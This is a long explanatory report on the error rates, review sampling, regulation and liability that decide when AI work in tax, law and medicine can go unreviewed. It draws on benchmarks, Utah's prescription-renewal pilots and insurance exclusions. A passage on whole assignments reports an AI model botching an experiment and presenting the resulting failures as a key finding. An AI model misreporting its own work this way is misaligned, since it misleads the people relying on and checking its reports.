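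The same method doesn't work for invented citations, because no one seems to have published how often late-2026 models produce them in full court filings. The missing figure matters little for now, because automatic citation checks are cheap enough to pay for themselves even where invented cases are rare.

### Clinical advice

Medicine has the best measurements because some of its tests grade how much harm an error could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) bases its test on 100 questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford, with ten variants of each. For every question, three physicians rated the actions that a reasonable or unreasonable adviser might suggest, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. An error counts as severe only if all three rated it severe.

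In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug and wanted the next dose. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the infusion more slowly, with other drugs to dampen any reaction.

In the mid-2026 results, advice from 20 prominent models and four clinical tools could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which look up medical references before they answer, did best. Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so a patient without access to a specialist would be safer with any of these systems than with no advice.

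Having a specialist spend eight minutes reviewing this advice costs about $34, the same as checking a scan. If 5% of severe errors lead to a serious injury, as assumed for scans, the break-even rate on total loss is also 1 in 1,400. The best measured rate, 2.9% or 1 in 34, is about 41 times the break-even rate.

Some of that gap comes from how the test counts omissions, which made up more than 80% of severe errors across all models. The automatic grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it. If a physician who reads the advice would supply everything it leaves out, only the harmful recommendations count. If these make up 20% of severe errors, they occur in about 0.6% of cases, or 1 in 170, which is still eight times the break-even rate. This estimate is probably too low for the best systems, because omissions make up a smaller share of their errors.

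AI systems can exceed the break-even error rate and still do better than the people who now do the work. Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 US generalist physicians, who answered some with an AI assistant and some without. The physicians' plans were better with the assistant, but still scored below those of the leading models working alone. The study scored physicians on a combined measure of useful and harmful recommendations, so it gives no severe-error rate for them to compare with the 2.9%. But the results suggest that generalists' unreviewed plans for similar cases would also exceed the break-even rate by a wide margin.

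The models also did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, argues more generally that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. Reaching an error rate of 1 in 1,400 depends above all on reliability, because a system that can handle a case must also handle every ordinary variation of it.

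### Sorting urgent patients from routine ones

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests a narrower task with newer models. Twenty models read summaries of 900 invented patients and had to flag those who needed more than routine care. The top model, Opus 5.5, missed 1.9% of the serious cases, and the next four missed 2.0% to 2.5%. Only the weakest model missed any cases of heart attack, pulmonary embolism or anaphylaxis. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each missed 11 of 25 pancreatic cancers.

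Most patients at an ordinary clinic have nothing serious. If one in 20 has a serious condition, the measured miss rate of 1.9% for serious cases means the AI misses about one patient in 1,050. A two-minute check costs $5, and if 5% of missed patients suffer a serious injury, the break-even rate is one in 9,700. One in 1,050 is about nine times that rate.

False alarms alone might justify a check. Opus 5.5 flagged 27.7% of the patients who needed only routine care, which would be about 26 in every 100 patients at that clinic. If a reviewer can cancel 70% of these false alarms, a $5 check per patient pays for itself if each false alarm costs more than about $27 in tests, referrals and the patient's time. GPT-5.2, an older model that Cortico included to measure progress, missed 2.0% of serious cases and flagged 40.4% of routine ones, so the newer models have mostly improved by raising fewer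 false alarms.

The measured miss rate could be too high, because some of the top models' remaining misses may be errors in the reference answers. In a validation round with seven models, the AI reviewers that wrote those answers disagreed with 16% of the misses the test had counted. The rate could also be too low, because the test leaves out cases that can't be settled from the summary alone. In an audit, the models gave unsafe answers on 27.0% of such cases, compared with 14.8% of the others. Cortico sells clinical software, and three of the top four models helped write the rules or the reference answers, which may have favored those models.

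### Whole assignments

In most of these tests, the AI answers one question and is given the relevant facts. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in three tests of professional work are so self-contained that even a high score would not show that AI can do a whole job.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models its own staff's work and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task in November. Claude Fable 5.2 satisfied 82% of the grading criteria on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields that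 include law and finance. A firm therefore can't infer from a general ranking which model will make fewer errors in its own work.

A score of 82% is the share of criteria met, so the share of assignments that were wrong could be higher than 18%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round with slightly older models, in which the leading models met 65% of the criteria, yet a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one assignment, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

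Fable 5.1 did pass one task, making basic charts. It could make an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. That success rate is high enough for charts because anyone can spot a bad one at a glance and make another.

Larger tests also find that AI systems seldom finish long assignments without a flaw. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes simulated projects lasting several weeks, with the facts spread over thousands of emails, messages and files. The best system, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* covers 1,490 assignments, including legal filings and financial models, from more than 250 professionals. Graders marked the work as pass or fail.

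Neither test measured how many of the failures would have harmed a client, but that may not matter much for long assignments. If three in four assignments need correction, a two-hour review that costs $600 and catches 70% of the problems pays for itself when an uncaught problem costs more than about $1,100. Few problems in deal documents or audits cost less than that.

### How far each task is from break-even

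The last column shows the estimated material error rate divided by the break-even rate on total loss. If this ratio is above 1, the AI system makes too many errors for its work to go unreviewed.

| Task | AI error rate in tests | Estimated AI material error rate | Human material error rate | Break-even rate, total loss | AI rate ÷ break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tax return | 18% | 1 in 22 to 1 in 5.5 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 13 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
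| Letter answering a legal question | 20% | 1 in 330 to 1 in 33 | 1 in 230 to 1 in 23 | 1 in 260 | 0.8 to 8 |
| Sorting urgent patients | 1.9% of serious cases | 1 in 1,050 | – | 1 in 9,700 | 9 |
| Specialist clinical advice | 2.9% | 1 in 170 to 1 in 34 | – | 1 in 1,400 | 8 to 41 |

Simple tax returns are the closest to meeting the break-even rate. The test used late-2026 models and an accountant reviewed its answers, so the best model's error rate probably either meets the break-even rate or is less than three times as high. Whether it meets the rate depends on how much harder the test's returns are than a firm's own.

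The estimate for legal letters is much weaker, since it relies on models from 2025 and on claims from one state. Newer models probably do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with lawyers.

Clinical advice exceeds the break-even error rate under every assumption in the table. At its measured error rate, the best system would pass only if fewer than about 1 in 800 of its severe errors led to a serious injury, compared with the 1 in 20 assumed here. It is therefore more certain that clinical advice fails than that its error rate is 41 times the break-even rate. The estimate for sorting patients, nine times the break-even rate, is less certain. It would be about 37 times if one in five missed patients suffered a serious injury, and the test used invented patients.

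Several of these tasks could go unreviewed if a firm counted only its private loss. The break-even error rate would then be 1 in 4 for a simple return and 1 in 14 for clinical advice at the scan's costs. The best systems' error rates are already below both without any adjustment.

For the other tasks with break-even rates, the evidence is indirect at best. If an AI system got estate-tax returns wrong as often as Fable 5.1 got TaxLab's returns wrong, its error rate would be ten times the break-even rate of 1 in 54. If one in ten of the failures that PYMNTS describes were material, 7.5% of assignments would contain a material error. That is about three times the break-even rate for a deal document and 21 times the rate for a short court filing. Visit notes, scans and prescription renewals need their own tests, but for methotrexate, even the lowest error rate in the table, 1 in 1,050, would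 be 37 times the break-even rate.

A second AI system could do some of the checking in place of a person. If the error rate on simple returns is 2.5 times the break-even rate, the second system would have to catch 60% of the remaining errors to reach break-even. For clinical advice, where the factor is 41, it would have to catch about 98%. Wu and colleagues found that a model from another company reviews advice better than the model that wrote it, but only by 2.6 points on their combined score. Models also make some of the same mistakes. On the sample question about state tax credits, 11 of the 18 failed the same essential point, so a second model would often have approved the first one's error.

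## Testing whether errors are rare enough to stop reviewing

A firm that wants to stop reviewing an AI system's output needs to know how often the system makes errors on work for the firm's own clients, and published tests give only a rough idea of this. The firm can measure the error rate while people still check everything, by counting the material errors they find. But rare errors take a long time to appear. If a reviewer has read 250 outputs without finding a material error, the system may be nearly perfect, or it may make one error in every 100 tasks, since a system with that error rate would complete 250 tasks without an error about 8% of the time.

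### The rule of three

If a system makes a material error in a share p of tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance of n tasks in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat an error rate as ruled out if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the highest rate not ruled out is

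p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 250 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. The table applies the rule to the earlier sections' break-even rates on total loss.

| Task | Break-even rate | Clean cases needed, perfect reviewer | Clean cases needed, catch rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tax return | 1 in 13 | 39 | 56 |
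| Payment category | 1 in 140 | 420 | 600 |
| Routine legal letter | 1 in 260 | 780 | 1,100 |
| Visit note or scan | 1 in 1,400 | 4,200 | 6,000 |
| Prescription renewal | 1 in 3,900 | 11,700 | 16,700 |
| Methotrexate renewal | 1 in 39,000 | 117,000 | 167,000 |

A bookkeeper with 500 payments a month could finish the payment test in five or six weeks, but a clinic with 500 methotrexate orders a month would need almost 20 years to finish its test, even with a perfect reviewer.

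Good systems often fail this test. A system whose true error rate is half the break-even rate has a 22% chance of finishing the test with no errors, and one at a tenth of the break-even rate has a 74% chance. A firm that finds an error can extend the test instead of starting again, because the bound becomes 4.7/n after one error and 6.3/n after two. This works as long as the firm doesn't choose to stop counting when the record looks best.

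Because the break-even rule concerns average losses, a firm could reasonably accept 80% confidence instead of 95% where mistakes are cheap and reversible. The bound would then be 1.6/n, and the payment test would require about 225 error-free cases instead of 420.

### Imperfect reviewers, new models and new clients

When reviewers find no material errors in n cases, the result limits only the rate of errors they would have noticed. If they catch a share d of material errors, the upper bound on the rate of all material errors is 3/(dn). Physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught about a third of the errors. With reviewers like them, it would take about 90,000 cases with no errors found to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

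A firm can estimate d by planting errors or by having two people read the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and six are the same. The first reader caught six of the second's eight, so her catch rate is about 75%. If her ten errors are about 75% of the total, there are about 13 errors, of which the two readers found 12. Both estimates are too optimistic if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

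Reviewers also object to work that is fine. Having a second reviewer check each objection removes false alarms, but if that reviewer sees only the objections, the error count can only go down. To find errors the first reviewer missed, the second also has to read some of the approved work.

A firm needs new evidence for each new version of the AI system. Repeating the whole test is expensive, but the firm can run its old cases through the new version and review only the answers that changed. If 300 of 30,000 answers differ, a reviewer reads only those 300. This shortcut fails if the developer trained the new version on those same cases, and a firm can't use it if its supplier changes the model without telling anyone.

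A change in the mix of clients can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 tax returns, four of the five material errors were in the 100 returns with foreign income. If the share of such clients rose from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate would rise from 0.5% to about 1.3%, which is above the break-even rate of 0.71% used there. A large test can also include few cases of a dangerous kind. If 300 of 30,000 error-free cases are of that kind, the upper bound on the error rate for that kind is 1%.

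### Sampling after review stops

Suppose a clinic renews 2,000 prescriptions a month for the cholesterol drug in the earlier example. A check costs $5 and catches 70% of material errors, and the break-even error rate is 1 in 190. The clinic checks every renewal before it goes out until it has checked about 815 in a row without finding a material error, which takes less than two weeks. From then on, a physician reviews a random sample of 200 renewals a month after they have gone out. This cuts the cost of checking from $10,000 a month to $1,000.

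The clinic should also restore full review if the latest 600 sampled renewals contain two material errors, and immediately if any renewal, sampled or not, causes a serious injury or nearly does. A new model or a new drug also requires full review until there is another run of 815 renewals without a material error.

| True material error rate | Errors expected in 600 sampled renewals | Chance of two or more |
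|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 1 in 190 (break-even) | 2.2 | 65% |
| 1 in 50 | 8.4 | 99.8% |

The rule misses a system at the break-even rate about a third of the time, but at that rate the clinic loses nothing by not reviewing. The rule detects a serious rise in errors quickly. If the error rate jumped to 1 in 50, a single month's sample would have a 77% chance of revealing it, although about 40 wrong renewals would have gone out that month.

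Sampling is close to useless for methotrexate. At the break-even error rate of 1 in 39,000, a reviewer who reads 200 renewals a month would find one error every 23 years.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements for a company called Doctronic, and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. To use Doctronic's system, a patient proves her identity, photographs the label of her medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system compares her answers with pharmacy records, then either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

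Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, reduces physician review of prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5% to 10% a month. The contract lists measures such as agreement between physicians and the AI system, but doesn't set a minimum level for any of them.

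Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a stricter first phase, with 250 prescriptions reviewed in each class of drug. The state later adopted that version. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the threshold rose from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each medication group, and the office must still approve the move to the second phase. The change matters because *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs in the pilot, so the old threshold would have averaged little more than one prescription per drug.

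There seems to be no published record of Doctronic's system renewing prescriptions without a physician's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Its first term ran until October 2026, and it could continue after that only with a new decision by the state. In the same month, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that Utah had approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

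In the pilot's first five months, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, this step could only raise the agreement rate.

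If the remaining 3% were all material errors, the error rate would be more than 100 times the break-even rate for a typical renewal, but they probably weren't. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Those are the company's own ratings, but the state has since started an independent evaluation.

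Even if the first 250 cases in a drug group had contained no material errors, the error rate could still have been as high as 1.2%. At that rate, the next 1,000 patients would receive about 12 materially wrong renewals. If 2% of those errors caused serious injury, as assumed earlier for renewals, the chance of at least one such injury would be about one in five, or lower if the later review prevented some injuries. Checking those 1,000 renewals in advance would cost about $5,000. If the second phase were also free of material errors, the 1,250 cases would put an upper limit on the error rate of 1 in 420, or 1 in 290 if checking caught only 70% of errors. That is low enough for drugs with as little risk from errors as the cholesterol drug, but far above the 1 in 3,900 required for a typical renewal.

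Repeat customers weaken the evidence further. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the system misunderstands a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three prescriptions wrong, so 250 prescriptions can provide much less information than they would if each were for a different patient.

### What justified going further

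Utah needs more than a count of error-free cases to justify letting the system act alone. Part of the justification is the list of drugs it can renew, which leaves out controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Methotrexate isn't on the list. A clinician has already prescribed every drug the system renews, and a pharmacist still dispenses it and can send a doubtful renewal to a physician.

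The state also questions how much review patients get now. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that covering physicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual attention, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, based on pharmacy records alone. But the memorandum concedes that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness, because kidney function or blood pressure may have changed since the last visit. An emergency refill also usually involves a pharmacist who can talk to the patient.

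The memorandum's other argument is that patients come to harm when they can't renew a prescription in time. The break-even rule can include this harm by adding the cost of delay to the cost of review. If waiting for a physician costs patients an average of $20 each (an invented figure), the cost of a check rises from $5 to $25, and the break-even error rate for a typical renewal rises from 1 in 3,900 to 1 in 780. When the state reported on the pilot's first three months, it had no robust evidence of benefits from avoiding such delays.

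Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension in April 2026, arguing that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This answers the board's concern only for the pilot's first phase. The state later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the drug list. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days.

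Doctronic also has a financial reason to end review. It charges $4 a renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review, less than the $5 a two-minute check would cost. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, after physicians judged 31% of its referrals overly cautious. The tested version referred those extra cases to physicians as too doubtful to approve, so its record on the renewals it did approve would be a poor predictor of errors in them.

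### Agreement is not accuracy

Later pilots have numerical targets. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement rate of 91%, or 97% after a second opinion, would miss both targets. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that physicians reviewing Doctronic's work agreed with the AI system about as often as they agreed with each other, so even a system that made no errors might miss them.

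Passing wouldn't establish a low enough error rate either. A system that just met the 99% target would have nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. It would meet the break-even rate for a typical renewal only if no more than about one in 35 of those disagreements was a material error. Any errors that the physicians overlooked would lower that limit.

Nolla Health, which treats mild acne with creams and gels, faces a more relevant test. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, pilots of this kind need at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that should block treatment. Only patients with such a condition can show whether the system detects it. If 15 of 300 patients have one and the system blocks treatment for all 15, it could still be missing up to 18% of such patients. After full review ends, physicians must check at least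 10% of cases a month, and a severe adverse event returns the system to full review.

The state requires companies in these pilots to insure themselves or buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Yet its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum called for the state to have Doctronic remove the disclaimer and lift the limit for renewals. The state now forbids such broad disclaimers in its pilots.

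### Screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system, is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has also cleared competing systems. LumineticsCore checks for one disease in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with that disease. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

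Instead of phasing out review case by case, its developer ran a trial in primary care clinics before authorization and compared the system's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images. Among 819 patients with usable results, the system found 173 of the 198 who had the disease, or 87%, and correctly cleared about 91% of those who didn't. Both figures exceeded targets set before the trial. Because the graders had more detailed images, this comparison is better evidence than asking a physician whether the system's answer looks right.

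The system missed disease in 25 of the 819 patients, or about 1 in 33, which no rule based on clean cases would permit. The FDA could still reasonably authorize it because the disease usually develops slowly, a missed patient should be tested again a year later, and many people with diabetes don't get an eye examination at all. In the ACCESS trial, all the young patients offered an AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. If 100 such patients had the disease, a system that finds 87% of cases would find 87, while a perfect specialist would find 22 because only 22 would attend. The benefit is smaller among adults, who attend more often.

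Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system, carries malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for its results. A physician who used it for a patient outside its authorized scope couldn't count on that protection.

### An AI law firm and guaranteed tax software

Garfield.Law, which England's solicitors' regulator authorized in 2025, uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It drafts reminders, formal demands and court documents. The regulator didn't let the system propose case law, which removes the risk of invented citations. The client has to approve each step, but a client such as a plumber chasing an unpaid invoice isn't qualified to check the legal work.

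One founder, a solicitor, planned to check every output at first and then move to sampling. Neither the firm nor the regulator seems to have published the number of clean cases required or any error rate. By the table above, routine letters would need about 1,100 clean checks at a catch rate of 0.7, and court forms would need a separate test. Reminder letters start at £2, so the firm can't pay a solicitor to spend five minutes on each one. Named solicitors remain responsible for the work, and English rules require a law firm set up as a company to carry at least £3 million of insurance per claim.

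Tax software has gone unreviewed for much longer. TurboTax and H&R Block sell programs to taxpayers who file their own returns, and promise to pay penalties and interest caused by the software's calculation errors. They don't cover the tax itself or mistakes in what the customer entered. In the earlier example of a $1,500 underpayment, the company would pay the $520 of interest and penalty if the program had miscalculated, but nothing if the customer had put income in the wrong place.

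The rule of three is poorly suited to such calculations. Conventional tax software applies fixed rules, so once a developer has verified a rule, the same inputs should give the same answer every time. Test returns therefore need to cover every rule and the ways rules combine, and running thousands of similar returns adds little. A wrong rule affects every customer it applies to. But an AI system that reads a customer's documents and decides what the figures mean has to be tested on representative cases. A guarantee limited to calculations doesn't cover its misreadings.

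## Who bears the loss when unreviewed work is wrong

A company that promises to pay penalties caused by its tax software takes on a loss that would otherwise fall on the customer. Most AI work comes with no such promise, so who bears the loss depends on professional rules, courts, contracts and insurance policies. The person who decides whether to review the work usually bears only part of it.

Let f be the share of the loss that the decision-maker bears and g the share of the review cost that she pays. If fixing a caught error costs nothing, review is worthwhile for her only when

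p > gc / (dfL)

In the earlier example of a $50 check and a $10,000 error, the break-even error rate was 1 in 140. It would rise to 1 in 14 if the firm paid for the whole check but bore only a tenth of the loss, and to 71% if it bore only a hundredth.

Clients can also bear some of the cost of review. Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft. If clients in effect pay nine-tenths of the cost of review, the firm pays the remaining tenth. If it also bears a tenth of the loss from an error, its break-even error rate returns to 1 in 140. On a fixed fee, the firm pays for the whole review and has more reason to skip it.

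### Rules that require a person

Professional rules can require review even where it costs more than it saves. Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, though the opinion is only advisory because each state writes its own binding rules. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to read every contract in the set. This resembles the testing described in the previous section, but the opinion sets no sample size or acceptable error rate.

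The opinion is stricter about legal advice and negotiation, which a lawyer may not leave to AI alone. Of the legal tasks compared with AI error rates earlier, the letter answering a client's question came closest to break-even. But that letter is legal advice, so a lawyer would still have to be involved even if the AI system's error rate fell far below 1 in 260.

Lawyers must also review what they file in court, however accurate their AI tools are. A lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts behind it. Snape reports that in June 2026 Rhode Island's Supreme Court issued guidance telling lawyers to verify AI-generated citations and legal assertions before filing.

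Tax rules are less specific about how closely a return must be reviewed. Treasury Circular 230, which governs lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS, requires due diligence in preparing and filing returns. It presumes diligence when a practitioner relies on another person's work and took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. Whether an AI system could count as that person is untested, so a CPA who signs an AI draft can't safely rely on the presumption. A separate rule requires an individual to sign a return prepared for a fee. A firm could therefore review just a sample of its simple returns only if its signers could show that sampling was diligent.

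The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's supervision standard for audits of listed companies lets the depth of review vary with the risk of a misstatement and the skill of the people doing the work. A firm may therefore review a low-risk procedure less closely, but no error rate would let it issue an opinion without review by the partner and the second reviewer. For fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the board also sets out what auditors should consider when they investigate items that software flags.

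The Federation of State Medical Boards suggested in April 2024 that boards hold clinicians, not AI makers, responsible for errors, according to the website AI Standard of Care. Boards can restrict a license but can't award damages, so their discipline puts pressure on the clinician without compensating the patient. A stricter Texas rule has, since September 2025, required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all the records created with it, no matter how rarely the AI errs.

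Duties like these deter people only if breaking them is likely enough to have consequences. Suppose a lawyer saves $15,000 a year by not reading 300 letters, and a suspension would cost her $200,000. On money alone, the duty changes her decision only if the yearly chance of suspension is above 7.5%. Courts find invented citations because opponents look them up, but nobody outside the firm routinely checks a letter of advice.

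### Negligence claims

A professional who breaks one of these duties usually owes the client money only if the client proves that carelessness caused a loss. A court that applied the Hand formula would weigh the cost of review against the client's whole loss, but most errors never reach a court.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment on how jurors might judge a physician who follows or rejects AI advice. In the study, 2,000 US adults read about a case in which an AI system recommended a drug dose and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the physician more favorably if she accepted a recommendation for the standard dose than if she rejected it, but rejecting a recommendation for an unusual dose gave her no similar advantage.

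*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) examined how participants judged missed diagnoses. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI system also missed the bleed, and 73% when the system found it but the radiologist overruled the finding. Telling participants how often the system's alarms were false lowered the last figure to about 49%.

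The result of the second study gives radiologists a reason to accept AI findings they doubt, which would make them worse at stopping false alarms. But the effect on the break-even rate is small. If overruling the AI system raised the cost of claims in proportion, from 56 to 73, the private break-even rate for a scan would fall from 1 in 14 to about 1 in 18.

In both studies, a physician had reviewed the case and made a judgment. A professional who did not review the work would have to defend that choice, and her best evidence would be a record of tests on similar work. No published US court opinion seems to have ruled on that defense in medicine, law or accounting.

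The closest decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after traveling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind US courts, and an airline isn't a professional adviser, but Air Canada had to pay for an answer that no employee had reviewed.

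### Vendor contracts

A firm that compensates a client for an AI error might try to recover the money from the AI system's supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic and other developers have comparable terms.

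If ten lawyers each use a tool that costs $60 a month, their firm pays $7,200 a year. Under a cap of one year's fees, that is the most the firm could recover, and it is about 3.5% of an average paid malpractice claim in Missouri. The cap applies to the whole agreement, so the limit would still be $7,200 if a fault harmed 40 clients. The firm might recover nothing, because the contracts typically don't guarantee that the system will perform well. Staff who use personal accounts for client work could recover even less. OpenAI's terms for individuals have set the cap at a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater.

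Some developers promise to cover customers against intellectual property claims, which would help a firm whose AI-drafted newsletter copied a photograph, but not one whose AI-drafted contract omitted a payment date. Insurance Insider, a trade publication, reports that companies selling AI tools for lawyers also push liability onto the firms that use them. Large customers can sometimes negotiate, but CSIS writes that even they routinely accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies make leading models.

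Digital Diagnostics is an exception in accepting responsibility for its eye-screening system's results, but that system does one narrow task with a measured error rate. A company that sells a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it for a low-stakes task or for drafting a methotrexate order.

A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract, so an injured patient who never signed it might sue the vendor directly. She would have to show that the vendor owed her a duty or sold a defective product, and courts have decided little about how either applies to AI advice.

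### General liability exclusions

*General liability insurance* covers accidents such as a visitor's fall, damage to other people's property, and a few other harms such as defamation. Most recent AI exclusions apply to general liability policies, but most losses from unreviewed professional work fall under professional liability policies.

The insurance broker Gallagher wrote in November 2026 that most insurance policies still neither mention nor exclude AI. A claim under this *silent cover* depends on wording written without AI in mind. In Gallagher's survey, a fifth of insurance professionals said their customers had already had AI-related losses or claims. Among those with losses, just over half had full cover, 44% partial and 3% none. The survey covered more than professional mistakes, and "partial" may sometimes mean only that the customer paid a deductible.

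Insurers that want to end silent cover in general liability can use standard wording from ISO, a Verisk business that drafts policy forms for much of the US industry. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three ISO forms for harm arising out of generative AI.

| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
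| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

A law firm whose AI-written newsletter defamed a competitor could lose its general liability cover for the claim because of the CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 exclusion. Neither exclusion would affect a client who lost money because of a badly drafted contract, since general liability insurance doesn't normally pay for that kind of loss. An overdose is a bodily injury, but clinics rely on malpractice insurance to cover it because their general liability policies usually exclude professional services.

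ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Speakers cited in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* noted that such definitions don't distinguish a company's own tools from services it buys, and predicted a "broad sweep" when claims arrive.

Insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it, and may never put it in a policy. Regulators approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

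Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions through July 31, 2026. Of these, 2,369 (58%) were in force. Nearly all the records (3,955) concerned cover that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, such as general liability and umbrella policies. Because the ISO forms are optional, an insurer may have an exclusion in force with a regulator but leave it out of most of its policies.

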